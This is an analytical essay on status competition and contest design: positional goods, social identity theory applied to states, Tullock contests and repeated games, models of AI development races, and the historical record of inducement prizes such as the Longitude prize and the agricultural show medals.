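The economist Robert Frank argued in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) that people partly choose whom they will be ranked against, and that they give up pay for a high rank. A worker who wants to be near the top can join a firm with less productive colleagues, but somebody has to fill the lower places. Frank observed that pay within a firm varies less than the value of what workers produce. On his account, the most productive workers accept less than the value of their work in return for their high rank, and the least productive are paid more than the value of theirs to make up for their low rank. Both can come out ahead, even with only one ranking, if the worker at the bottom cares less about rank and more about money than the worker at the top.

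Fred Hirsch, the economist who introduced the term "positional good," was more skeptical. *Allocating Positional Goods* (Xiao, 2024) quotes his remark that if everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), Hirsch applied this to education. As more people earn degrees, employers ask for higher degrees for the same jobs, and applicants study for extra years just to keep their place in line.

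Hirsch's argument limits what Nozick's solution can do. A new ranking can create esteem, but it doesn't create more senior jobs or more houses with sea views. A town's chess champion and its best poet may each feel they are the best at something and still bid against each other for the same house.

Offering more grades of a positional good doesn't always help either. In Xiao's model, a seller who does so without excluding anyone can leave buyers as a group better or worse off, depending on how the buyers differ. Besley notes in *Status Incentives* that the status a title such as "employee of the month" conveys depends on how scarce it is. An organization that invents titles to please everyone may only reduce the status each one conveys.

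*Polycentric status contests* (2026) is more optimistic. Its economic model predicts that markets tend to break up the worst status hierarchies into competing ones, while governments often prop up a single hierarchy. Nozick also distrusted central direction. He thought that if a whole society campaigned to stop people from ranking each other on one scale, people would start ranking each other by how much they contributed to the campaign.

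### Respect in small groups

Studies of income confirm that people compare themselves with particular groups. *Social Status in Economic Theory* (2010) describes research in which people said how much income they would need to reach various levels of satisfaction. Their answers depended on both their own income and the average income of their reference group. In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), the economist Erzo Luttmer found that Americans were less happy when their neighbors earned more, especially if they socialized in the neighborhood.

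In *The Local Ladder Effect*, Anderson, Kraus and colleagues (2011) compared how well respect and income predict well-being. They studied 80 members of 12 student groups, such as sororities, and measured each student's standing from other members' ratings, the student's own rating and the leadership posts they had held. Standing in the group predicted well-being (standardized coefficient 0.35), but family income relative to other members did not (0.02). A survey of 315 Americans, who rated the respect they received in their three most important groups, found a similar difference.

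In an experiment, Anderson and colleagues then asked 228 people to compare themselves with those at the top or bottom of a ladder. When the ladder represented respect in their own groups, people who compared themselves with the bottom reported greater well-being than those who compared themselves with the top. When it represented wealth, education and job status, the direction of the comparison made no difference.

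They also followed 116 business students from a month before graduation until nine months after it. The students' average household income rose from the $35,000–$50,000 bracket to the $75,000–$100,000 bracket, but their average life satisfaction barely changed, from 5.07 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale. Students' happiness tended to rise or fall with the respect they gained or lost in moving from their class to their workplace. This fits Frank's account of choosing a pond, but students who became happier for other reasons may have started to rate their standing more highly.

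None of these studies tested whether a society with more groups has more total satisfaction. The survey suggests one limit, because people who felt respected in one of their groups tended to feel respected in the others. The three ratings had a reliability coefficient of 0.62, which implies an average correlation of about 0.35 between pairs of ratings. Some people are therefore in C's position, with little respect anywhere. The true overlap may be smaller, since confident people may rate themselves highly in every group. Even a correlation of 0.35 leaves many people who do much better in one group than in another.

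Respect may also be less scarce than rank. The average position in a ranking is always the middle, but the business students rated their own standing at 4.63 out of 7 in their class and 5.16 at work, both above the midpoint of the scale. Self-flattery may explain some of this, but colleagues can also admire one another for different things.

### Dividing one ranking into classes

An organizer who can't create a second ranking can still divide the first one into classes, as museums do with their donors. In *Contests for Status*, Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007) worked out how to do this when contestants care only about status. In their model, a contestant's status is the number of people in lower classes minus the number in higher ones. Contestants know their own ability but not their rivals', and effort is easier for those with more ability.

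The table applies their formulas to four contestants whose abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Classes | Status, from lowest to highest | Total status | Expected total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person in a separate class | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Two below, two above | −2, −2, 2, 2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Three below, one above | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Everyone in one class | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

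Total status is zero however the organizer divides people into classes, but effort changes a great deal. Finer classes make these four people work harder without raising their total status, so as a group they end up worse off.

Moldovanu and colleagues assume that the organizer wants as much effort as possible. The best division then always puts exactly one person in the top class. If strong performers are not too rare, each contestant should have a separate class. If they are rare enough, everyone below the winner should share one class, so that the many middling contestants have a reasonable chance at a large reward and the rare star has a reason to try hard.

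How finely an organizer should rank competitors depends on the contest. A published list that separates rivals by a tenth of a point gives each of them a reason to work for the next tenth. Someone running a useful scientific competition may want all of that effort. Someone worried about a dangerous race should want less of it, and the same model suggests putting the competitors in a few broad classes.

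### Can states choose another scale?

To apply these ideas to countries, scholars most often use social identity theory, which the social psychologists Tajfel and Turner (1979) developed. It holds that people take part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, and so want their group to compare well with others. In the experiments that inspired the theory, researchers divided people into two groups by a trivial test or at random, then asked them to award money to anonymous members of both. People favored their own group, and often accepted less money for it if that put it further ahead of the other.

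A group that can't win on the accepted scale may propose a new one, take pride in a trait that others look down on, or compare itself with a different group. Tajfel and Turner called this social creativity. They cite a study of children who had to build a hut with worse materials than their rivals and turned to making things around it instead. The children then had to persuade others that these additions counted. Tajfel and Turner expected tension to rise when the group on top sees a new scale as a threat to its superiority.

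*Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko, 2010) used the theory to classify how China and Russia had sought status since the Cold War. Besides creativity, a state can try to join the leading group by imitating it, or compete with it directly. According to their International Security policy brief, *Prestige Matters*, both countries competed with the United States for prestige in the 1990s and did badly. China's missile tests near Taiwan alarmed its neighbors, and Russia found no partners for an alliance against Washington.

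China and Russia then looked for prestige in ways that did not challenge the United States. China sponsored talks on North Korea's nuclear program and joined regional organizations. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Russia presented itself as an equal partner in the war on terror. It shared intelligence, accepted American bases in Central Asia and withdrew from its bases in Cuba and Vietnam.

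Russia's change of course did not last. Larson and Shevchenko attribute this largely to Washington's decisions to invade Iraq without consulting Moscow and to keep a Cold War restriction on trade. By August 2008, Russian troops were in Georgia. If this account is right, Russia had found another scale on which to seek status, but the audience it cared about most gave that scale little weight. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) offers another explanation, that Russia has been more confrontational than China because a declining power takes more risks for status than a rising one.

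The political scientist Steven Ward argues in *Lost in Translation* (2017) that scholars have misapplied Tajfel and Turner's theory. These scholars expect a state to turn to geopolitical competition when others persistently refuse to admit it to the leading group. But Tajfel and Turner were describing individuals, who may leave a low-status group for a better one. Russia is itself the group, so it can't leave to join another. In *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics* (2019), Ward also objects to treating a state as if it had the psychology of one person.

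Ward argues that the theory, properly applied, predicts geopolitical competition only when people treat militarily or economically important resources as marks of status and leaders believe they can change the ranking. He tests the usual interpretation on Germany before the First World War and on imperial Japan, which should have suited it well, and finds serious problems in both. In his version, how a country measures status matters more than whether others deny it the status it wants. A country that feels undervalued is more dangerous if it measures its greatness by its fleet than if it takes pride in its universities.

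Statistical evidence suggests that feeling undervalued matters too. Jonathan Renshon's *Status Deficits and War* (2016) used a network-based measure of states' standing and found that states with less status than they could expect were more likely to start wars and militarized disputes. These states may also differ from others in ways that make them belligerent, so the link does not prove that the shortfall caused the fighting.

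Renshon also found that starting and winning conflicts raised a state's status over the next five and ten years, which would make war a rational way to seek status. *Status from fighting* (Ward 2020) disputes this. Earlier work had assumed that a state's diplomatic rank changes linearly with its material power. When Ward dropped that assumption, the apparent benefit of starting conflicts disappeared and the benefit of winning them shrank.

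Like Anderson's students, states seem to care most about their peers. Renshon divided states into communities and found that shortfalls within a community mattered especially. According to H-Diplo's roundtable on his later book, his hypothesis is that dissatisfaction within the peer group predicts conflict better than dissatisfaction with global rank. This weakens the case for dividing the world into smaller groups to make it safer. More groups mean more first places, but each group also has members who feel they rank too low, and the rivals they resent are often nearby.

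Having several audiences can even protect an aggressor from disgrace. Røren's *The Belligerent Bear* examines how Russia's standing changed after it annexed Crimea in 2014. The other members of the G-8, a club of large industrial economies, expelled it, but its status in the UN Security Council stayed the same. In American opinion articles about the great powers, writers who had described Russia as a fallen superpower began to treat it as a serious rival, even while many condemned the annexation. Russia lost its place in the G-8 but gained standing as a great power, which it may have valued more. More rankings make a rivalry safer only if the new ones reward harmless conduct and the competitors care about them.

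### Is AI leadership one ranking or several?

AI developers have many rankings to choose from. A company that trails in general ability can advertise the lowest price, the best coding tool or the strongest model that anyone can download. A government can boast of its research, or of how widely its factories and hospitals use AI, instead of claiming the most capable model.

But these rankings overlap, because a more capable model tends to be better at mathematics, coding and science at once. In the two-person example, if A wins both rankings and B loses both, their total satisfaction is zero whatever weights they choose. The audiences also overlap, since investors, large customers and researchers looking for jobs all pay attention to general ability. Nozick noticed that when people can't observe the quality they care about most, they infer it from one they can see. Nobody can observe overall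 leadership in AI directly, so a few well-known tests may come to represent it.

Tajfel and Turner also distinguished competition for standing from competition for real resources. They thought a group that loses a fair contest for standing may accept the result, but a group deprived of a reward is likely to resent the winner. A developer with the best coding tool may gain standing, but this won't make up for customers lost to a better general model unless enough people buy the tool.

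For these reasons, AI leadership among the largest developers probably works more like one ranking than several. Smaller companies may find it easier to specialize, because they have less chance of winning the general race and may have fewer kinds of customers to satisfy. One test would be whether developers that become clear leaders in a specialty then spend less on pursuing the lead in general ability.

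Governments could have more freedom than companies to choose which ranking they compete on, since a country doesn't go out of business when another country has a better AI model. Ward's two conditions suggest why they may not use that freedom. AI leadership already meets the first, because it brings both power and prestige. It meets the second if Washington and Beijing believe the lead is still open. In that case, a prize for the best use of AI in hospitals is unlikely to distract either government from pursuing the lead.

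## Which rules keep a contest from turning dangerous?

If the main AI rivals care about the same ranking, how dangerous their competition becomes depends largely on its rules. A bounded contest, such as a football league, has limited stakes and agreed rules, and the loser can compete again. In a decisive race, such as a war of conquest, the winner may gain an advantage that ends the competition. Two simple models from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, help explain why rivals might take more risks in a decisive race.

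### Ten small prizes or one large one

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock described a contest in which each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. It works like a raffle, where someone who buys 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30 percent chance of winning and the losers don't get their money back.

Suppose *n* identical rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. If one of them spends effort *x* and the others together spend *Y*, the first can expect to gain *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. More effort raises the expected prize at a rate of *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)², so the rival does best to add effort until that rate falls to 1, the amount each extra unit of effort subtracts from the gain. In equilibrium, when nobody can gain by changing only their own effort, all the rivals spend the same amount. *Y* is then (*n* − 1)*x*, so *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

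When two rivals compete for a prize of 100, each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning. Their chances would be the same if both spent almost nothing.

Suppose the organizer instead splits the prize into ten rounds worth 10 each. Each rival puts in 2.5 units of effort a round, so the total is still 25, but the danger may be much lower. People in a hurry might skip formalities first and essential tests only later, which would make danger rise faster than effort. If danger grows with the square of effort in each round, the single contest produces 25² = 625 units of danger per rival, while the ten rounds together produce 10 × 2.5² = 62.5.

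This result depends on how danger grows with effort. If danger rose in proportion to effort, splitting the prize would make no difference. Ten rounds could be more dangerous than one if each ended with the release of a new and poorly understood system, which would be risky however little effort went into it. The model also assumes that rivals have equal ability, care only about their average winnings and gain no advantage in one round from having won the last. The final assumption fails if the winner can spend the prize on the next round.

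### When restraint can last

The other model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every round, two rivals each choose to take care or rush. Each gets 3 points if both take care and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, that rival gets 5 and the careful one gets nothing. In a single round, rushing earns a rival more points whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both took care than if both rushed.

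Repetition can change this, because a rival who rushes now may suffer for it later. Suppose each rival takes care until the other rushes, and then rushes in every round that follows. Let *d* be the weight a rival gives to the next round compared with the current one. Taking care forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Rushing now brings 5, then 1 in every later round, for a total worth of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Taking care is worth at least as much as rushing if *d* is 0.5 or more.

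A rival who gives the future a weight of 0.9 therefore has good reason to hold back. But if each round has a 50 percent chance of ending the game, the effective weight falls to 0.45, because the next round comes only half the time. Restraint is then worth about 5.5 and rushing about 5.8, so the rival does better by rushing. A bigger reward for rushing also makes restraint harder to sustain. If that reward rises from 5 to 9, *d* has to be at least 0.75 for restraint to hold. A decisive race combines both problems, since winning may end the game and also bring a far larger reward than any ordinary round.

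The model assumes that each rival can see whether the other took care, can retaliate, and faces the same payoffs in every round. The rivals also must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would both rush in that round, which would remove the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first. Even when the rivals value future rounds enough to make restraint possible, they may still both rush forever if they distrust each other.

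The loser also has to be able to compete again. The level scores in highland football protected the losers' honor, but a company that has run out of money can't retaliate in the next round, even if it lost honorably.

### Paying to win nothing

Both models leave out the wish to win for its own sake. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 Tullock contest experiments played for money. In 28 of them, participants spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72 percent, and in some experiments the average participant lost money.

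Some of this was probably confusion, but some people also seem to enjoy winning. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, groups of four competed over 30 rounds for a prize of 120. He then asked them to bid for a prize of zero, and told them they would have to pay whatever they bid. More than 40 percent still bid something. Those who bid more for the zero prize also tended to bid more for the real one (correlation 0.31). Sheremeta warns that some may have misunderstood the contest or thought the experimenter wanted them to bid.

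The pleasure of winning weakens the case for many small contests. If a win is worth an extra *w* to each of two rivals, each puts in (*V* + *w*)/4 of effort. When *w* is 10, each puts in 27.5 in the single contest but 5 in each of the ten rounds, or 50 in all. If danger again grows with the square of effort, it is 756 in the single contest and 250 in the ten rounds, so splitting the prize cuts the danger by a factor of three instead of ten. If *w* is above about 32, the ten small contests are more dangerous than the large one. This assumes people enjoy a small win as much as a big one, which is doubtful. Still, an organizer can't count on small prizes to calm people who compete mainly for status.

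Other rules may help more. In experiments that Sheremeta reviewed, participants spent less when effort determined their share of the prize instead of their chance of winning all of it. Under that rule, nobody wins outright. When two contestants could talk, they usually agreed to spend almost nothing. Smaller budgets also reduced spending. In a four-person contest with an equilibrium effort of 22.5, people spent an average of 29.3 when each had 60 to spend and 21.0 when each had 40.

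In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) tested whether people would cheat for rank alone. They had 585 students in France, placed in groups of three, decode numbers into letters. Everyone received the same wage however much they decoded, and they could read magazines instead. Students who learned how they ranked decoded an average of 28.8 items per two-minute period, compared with 23.2 for those who did not.

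In some sessions, students could also pay to reduce a coworker's score anonymously. Each point of damage cost 5 percent of the wage for that period. About 35 percent of students did this at least once, although a higher rank earned them no money. When the screen also showed a gold medal for first place and a donkey hat for last, 51 percent did. Students mostly targeted the person ranked just above them.

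The chance to sabotage others removed most of the benefit of ranking. Average output fell to 25.5 items before any sabotage and to 25.1 afterward. So most of the loss came from students working less hard, probably because some did not want to work under those conditions.

Another group of students could buy fake output to raise their own scores, which is more like East German doping than an attack on a rival. Between 35 and 41 percent did so at least once, but the students worked almost as hard as when they had only a ranking. Students grouped with others from their own school sabotaged less and bought more fake output. Charness and colleagues also tried hiding the exact scores, so that students knew each coworker's output only to within two items. Half the students still sabotaged someone at least once.

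The stakes were tiny and nobody punished the saboteurs, so these percentages don't show how often companies would cheat. But a contest can harm competitors even when the prize is only a picture of a medal, so limiting the stakes is not enough. Organizers also need rules about how competitors may win and a way to catch those who break them.

### A race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a decisive AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

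The teams also differ from Tullock's players in caring about who else wins. To a team, its own success is worth 1, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0. A team doesn't mind who succeeds when enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting its safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *se* more to the team than a rival's win. But the cut also adds to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, the team chooses full safety.

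The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 1, which means the largest possible gap in capability gives as much advantage in the race as dropping every precaution.

| Probability of disaster | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
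| Everyone knows every team's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

The model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so these numbers are useful for showing how the risk changes, not for forecasting it. The risk falls when teams dislike each other less, and it usually rises when there are more teams. It also falls when μ is larger, because skill then matters more than haste.

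Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader is more careful the further ahead it is. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes only a fifth of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

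Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals build trust, share discoveries or merge. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same equations and explores a related remedy, in which developers promise in advance to share part of any enormous profits. Such a promise should work much like lower enmity, since a rival's victory would hurt the losers less.

Later models drop the assumption of a single race with one disaster that affects everyone equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers have to complete many rounds. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down, but skipping them risks a setback that destroys only that developer's gains, so a careful rival can end up ahead.

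*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers will learn of a developer's carelessness and refuse to buy its product. Suppose a careless developer works twice as fast as a careful one and so gets two-thirds of the market in each round instead of half. A 25 percent chance of exposure brings its expected share back to one-half. This calculation leaves out the cost of precautions, which makes carelessness more attractive, and the prize for finishing first. If that prize is large enough, losing a few rounds of sales would not deter anyone.

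An experiment with human participants supports part of this theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. The first finding matches the theory's prediction that weaker teams take fewer precautions when teams know only their own capability. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not by itself explain their choices.

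Real developers also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the teams in the 2013 model all assess the risk the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that whoever is most willing to abandon safety may win the race. It also argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

That is compatible with the finding that ignorance is safest, because the two concern different information. Restraint in the repeated game depends on rivals seeing each other's precautions, while the danger in the 2013 model comes from rivals knowing how close they are in capability. Rivals could therefore gain from publishing their safety practices without revealing how near they are to the next breakthrough. However, AI developers have strong commercial reasons to publicize their progress and keep their safety practices private.

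### Which kind of contest is AI?

The lead in AI has changed hands quickly, as it would in a repeated contest. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had joined it at the top, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra*.

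Other tests show similar changes. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra led on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Google has also shown that a developer can recover from falling behind. Its new model scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of the same class (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

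Frequent changes of leader don't prove that the contest will go on, since runners can swap the lead throughout a race that has only one winner. The scores also cover only models that companies have shown to outsiders, and a company may have a stronger one that it has kept private. If the race does turn out to be decisive, close competition is dangerous, because in the 2013 model a leader takes the fewest precautions when a rival is just behind.

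The main reason to expect a decisive race is that companies increasingly use AI to build AI. The company with the best model could use it to improve the next one faster than its rivals could, so its lead would keep growing. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

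METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed, but stressed that the figure was very uncertain. It also concluded that faster growth in computing power for training could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for that conclusion.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions largely because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts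 at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive forecaster among them gave only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was more cautious about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

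Both findings could be right, since they concern different companies. If Anthropic were speeding up and its rivals were not, its lead should grow, but Fable 5.2 was alone at the top of Epoch's index for only about a week. OpenAI may be speeding up too. Even if every company sped up equally, the same delay would matter more, because at double the pace, a rival three months behind is missing what used to be six months of progress.

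For the race to be decisive, the leader would also have to keep rivals from copying its methods, and then turn its lead into enough power to stop them from competing. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Theft would make it harder for one company or country to stay ahead, but it would also give more groups access to a dangerous system.

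The public evidence shows that AI competition has so far been a repeated contest, though there are signs that it may not remain one. The speed-up at Anthropic is probably real, but nobody has shown that it gives the company a lead that rivals can't close.

### What believing in a decisive race does

Rivals act on what they expect, so a false belief that the race is decisive can do much of the same damage as a true one. In the repeated game, a rival who wrongly thinks each round has a 50 percent chance of being the last will rush. Even if the other expected the contest to continue for decades, it will now do better by rushing too. Each can then cite the other's behavior as proof that it was right to rush.

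Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work). Supporters of racing treat the competition as a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, and that its supporters may overestimate what the winner would gain.

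Harmless contests are also less useful as substitutes when competitors believe their race will be decisive. A company that expects its next model to decide the race has little reason to move its best researchers to a project that might win a medal. It might still enter the harmless contest, but only with people and money it could spare.

The same belief can make rivals more willing to negotiate, if they also fear what the winner might build. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. But rivals who expect no later rounds can't enforce an agreement by threatening to retaliate in one. They would need to detect cheating and stop it before the cheater won.

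## Do prizes draw ambition toward useful problems?

An inducement prize is a reward promised in advance to whoever first meets a stated goal. The sponsor publishes a test and pays only if somebody passes it. Entrants choose their own methods and cover their own costs. Unlike a chess championship, which produces little besides the games, a prize contest may produce a better clock or a new vaccine, so it could be worth holding even if it didn't divert anyone from harmful competition.

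Governments and foundations pay for research more often with grants than with prizes. Grants arrive before the work is done, so they suit people without savings, and they also suit research whose results nobody can describe beforehand. But the funder has to decide whom to trust, and can't easily see how hard the recipients are working. A prize works better when the sponsor can describe the result but doesn't know who will achieve it or how.

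A patent rewards inventors by letting them exclude imitators for some years. The reward then depends on what customers will pay, which inventors can often judge better than officials. The drawback is that the patent holder's price shuts out some buyers. If a device costs £1 to make and the patent holder charges £3, someone who would pay £2 goes without it. If a sponsor instead pays the inventor and lets anyone copy the device, that person can buy one. This matters most when the people who need an invention are poor. However, the sponsor has to guess how large the reward should be. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that governments avoid this guess by auctioning patents to learn their value. They would buy most of the patents at a price based on the bids and let anyone use the inventions. A few patents, chosen at random, would go to the highest bidder, to give bidders a reason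 to bid honestly.

### Four famous prizes

| Prize | Sum offered | Sum spent by entrants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude, 1714 | Up to £20,000 | Unknown | John Harrison built a sea clock that was accurate enough |
| Orteig, 1919 | $25,000 | About $400,000, by a common estimate | Charles Lindbergh flew nonstop from New York to Paris in 1927 |
| Ansari X Prize, 1996 | $10 million | More than $100 million | A private crewed craft reached space twice within two weeks in 2004 |
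| DARPA Grand Challenge, 2004 | $1 million | No reliable total; press reports put one team's budget at about $3 million | The best driverless vehicle covered about 7 of 142 miles |
| DARPA Grand Challenge, 2005 | $2 million | No reliable total | Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course |

The British Parliament offered the Longitude prize because sailors could not tell how far east or west they were. To win the full £20,000, a method had to be accurate to half a degree. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so half a degree is two minutes of time. On a six-week voyage, a clock could therefore gain or lose no more than about three seconds a day.

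Harrison's clock met that standard at sea in the 1760s, but he and the officials argued over whether one good clock was a practical method for a whole fleet. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) note in the working paper *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* that he had to wait until 1773 even for part of the money. In *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, Burton and Nicholas (2017) argue that the prize attracted key inventors, interim payments financed their research, and patents encouraged them to disclose their designs. If so, grants and patents contributed to the best-known success of a prize.

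The economic historian Zorina Khan thinks such stories have misled policymakers. Her *Inventing Prizes* includes the Longitude prize among several potentially misleading case studies. *Prestige and Profit* (Khan 2017) examines several thousand Royal Society of Arts awards, which some economists had cited as proof that prizes work. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, and it eventually concluded that its own prizes were futile.

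The Orteig contest was not even harmless. Six airmen died or disappeared while preparing for the flight or attempting it.

### Why entrants outspend the purse

In Tullock's model, *n* identical rivals competing for a prize worth *V* spend a total of *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. This is half the prize with two rivals and close to the whole prize with many. For the 26 teams that competed for the $10 million Ansari prize, the formula gives $9.6 million. According to Brunt and colleagues, the teams spent more than ten times as much. The overspending in Sheremeta's laboratory contests is too small to explain this, since his median excess of 72 percent would raise the total to only about $16.5 million.

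The teams were probably competing for more than the prize money. Under the formula, they would spend $100 million in total only if each valued winning at about $104 million. A winner could also hope for fame, customers and a lead in space tourism. Optimism may have added to the total. If each of the 26 teams believed it had a one-in-four chance of winning, the prize money alone could have seemed to justify spending up to $2.5 million per team, or $65 million in all. Some backers may also have paid for the pleasure of taking part. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, put more than $20 million into the winning craft.

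A sponsor who gets $100 million of work for $10 million has a bargain, but the losing teams paid for much of that work, and some of their work duplicated what others were doing. For someone who wants to redirect a rivalry, heavy spending is an advantage only if the money would otherwise have gone to something worse, and there is no sign that Allen's money would have.

### Medals for farm machines

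The most detailed historical study of inducement prizes is about farm machinery. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show almost every year from 1839 to 1939, and announced a year ahead which kinds of machine could win money or medals. Its engineers measured how hard horses had to pull each plow and tested reapers on working farms. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a machine that tied corn into sheaves, because no entry worked well enough. The American inventor Cyrus McCormick won it the following year with an improved model.

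The published version of *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) found that the prizes attracted many more competitors and that medals were particularly effective. In the working paper, which used data on 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards, doubling the prize money for a type of machine raised the number of entrants by about 7 percent, and each extra medal raised it by about 12 percent. A gold medal raised it by 53 percent, but in some versions of the analysis this effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant after accounting for prize money, because the society often offered gold medals and money together.

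Offering more awards attracted more entrants, but offering larger cash awards seems to have made little difference. The typical cash prize was only about a third of the price of a single machine, so few inventors can have entered for the money. A medal brought honor, but it was also excellent advertising, so prestige and profit are hard to separate as motives in a market like this.

The society may also have offered prizes in fields that were already advancing, which makes it hard to tell whether the prizes encouraged invention. But from 1856 to 1872, it rotated them among three groups of machines on a fixed three-year schedule, regardless of how fast each group was improving. In those years, a gold medal raised the number of patents for that type of machine by 12 to 16 percent, while doubling the prize money raised it by less than 1 percent. Over the whole century, neither had a detectable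 effect on patents.

Inventors might have produced those extra patents by giving up work on other machines. Of 454 people who entered at least twice during the rotation years, 95 switched to a different type of machine, but a prize did not make switching detectably more likely. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the shows, perhaps because they learned from the prizes what farmers wanted. Brunt and colleagues concluded in the working paper that redirected effort could not explain the increase, but in the 2012 article they said it could explain only part of it. Some inventors may also have delayed patenting until a prize year, or patented machines only because they were about to show them in public.

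This is the best evidence among these studies that a prize can create some new effort, though nobody knows how much. The competition did not make the manufacturers less competitive. In 1855 a group of established firms objected that the prizes were "an undue stimulus to competition," and the next year one maker complained that somebody would always be trying to find another improvement.

### Prizes for work already done

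Many prizes reward past achievements instead of setting a goal, but they can still affect what others work on. In a 2013 paper, the economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used American patents to track technologies that won prizes at the 1851 Crystal Palace Exhibition in London. Patenting in those technologies rose by 40 percent after 1851, compared with other exhibits. The result held when they allowed for earlier trends and patent quality.

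Moser and Nicholas also looked at technologies that had appeared on the front page of Scientific American. The comparison suggested that publicity was an important reason for the increase. If so, a sponsor may be able to attract inventors just by drawing attention to a promising field. Their result doesn't show how many of those inventors would otherwise have worked on something equally useful.

Modern scientific prizes also seem to attract people to a topic. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) links 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. It matches each topic with five others in the same discipline that were not linked to a prize. In the ten years before the prize, the matched topics had grown at nearly the same rate as the prizewinning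 ones on six measures, including papers, citations and the number of scientists entering the field.

The two groups began to diverge in the year after the prize. Ten years later, the prizewinning topics were producing 40 percent more papers than the matched ones and receiving 33 percent more citations. They also had 37 percent more new entrants and 47 percent more star scientists (the most cited 5 percent in their discipline). These are averages, and about 40 percent of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their own matched group.

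Money explains little of the difference. Among 2,853 topics with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, grants stayed flat after the prize. Topics grew faster after prizes that carried money, but their growth depended much more on how recent the winning work was.

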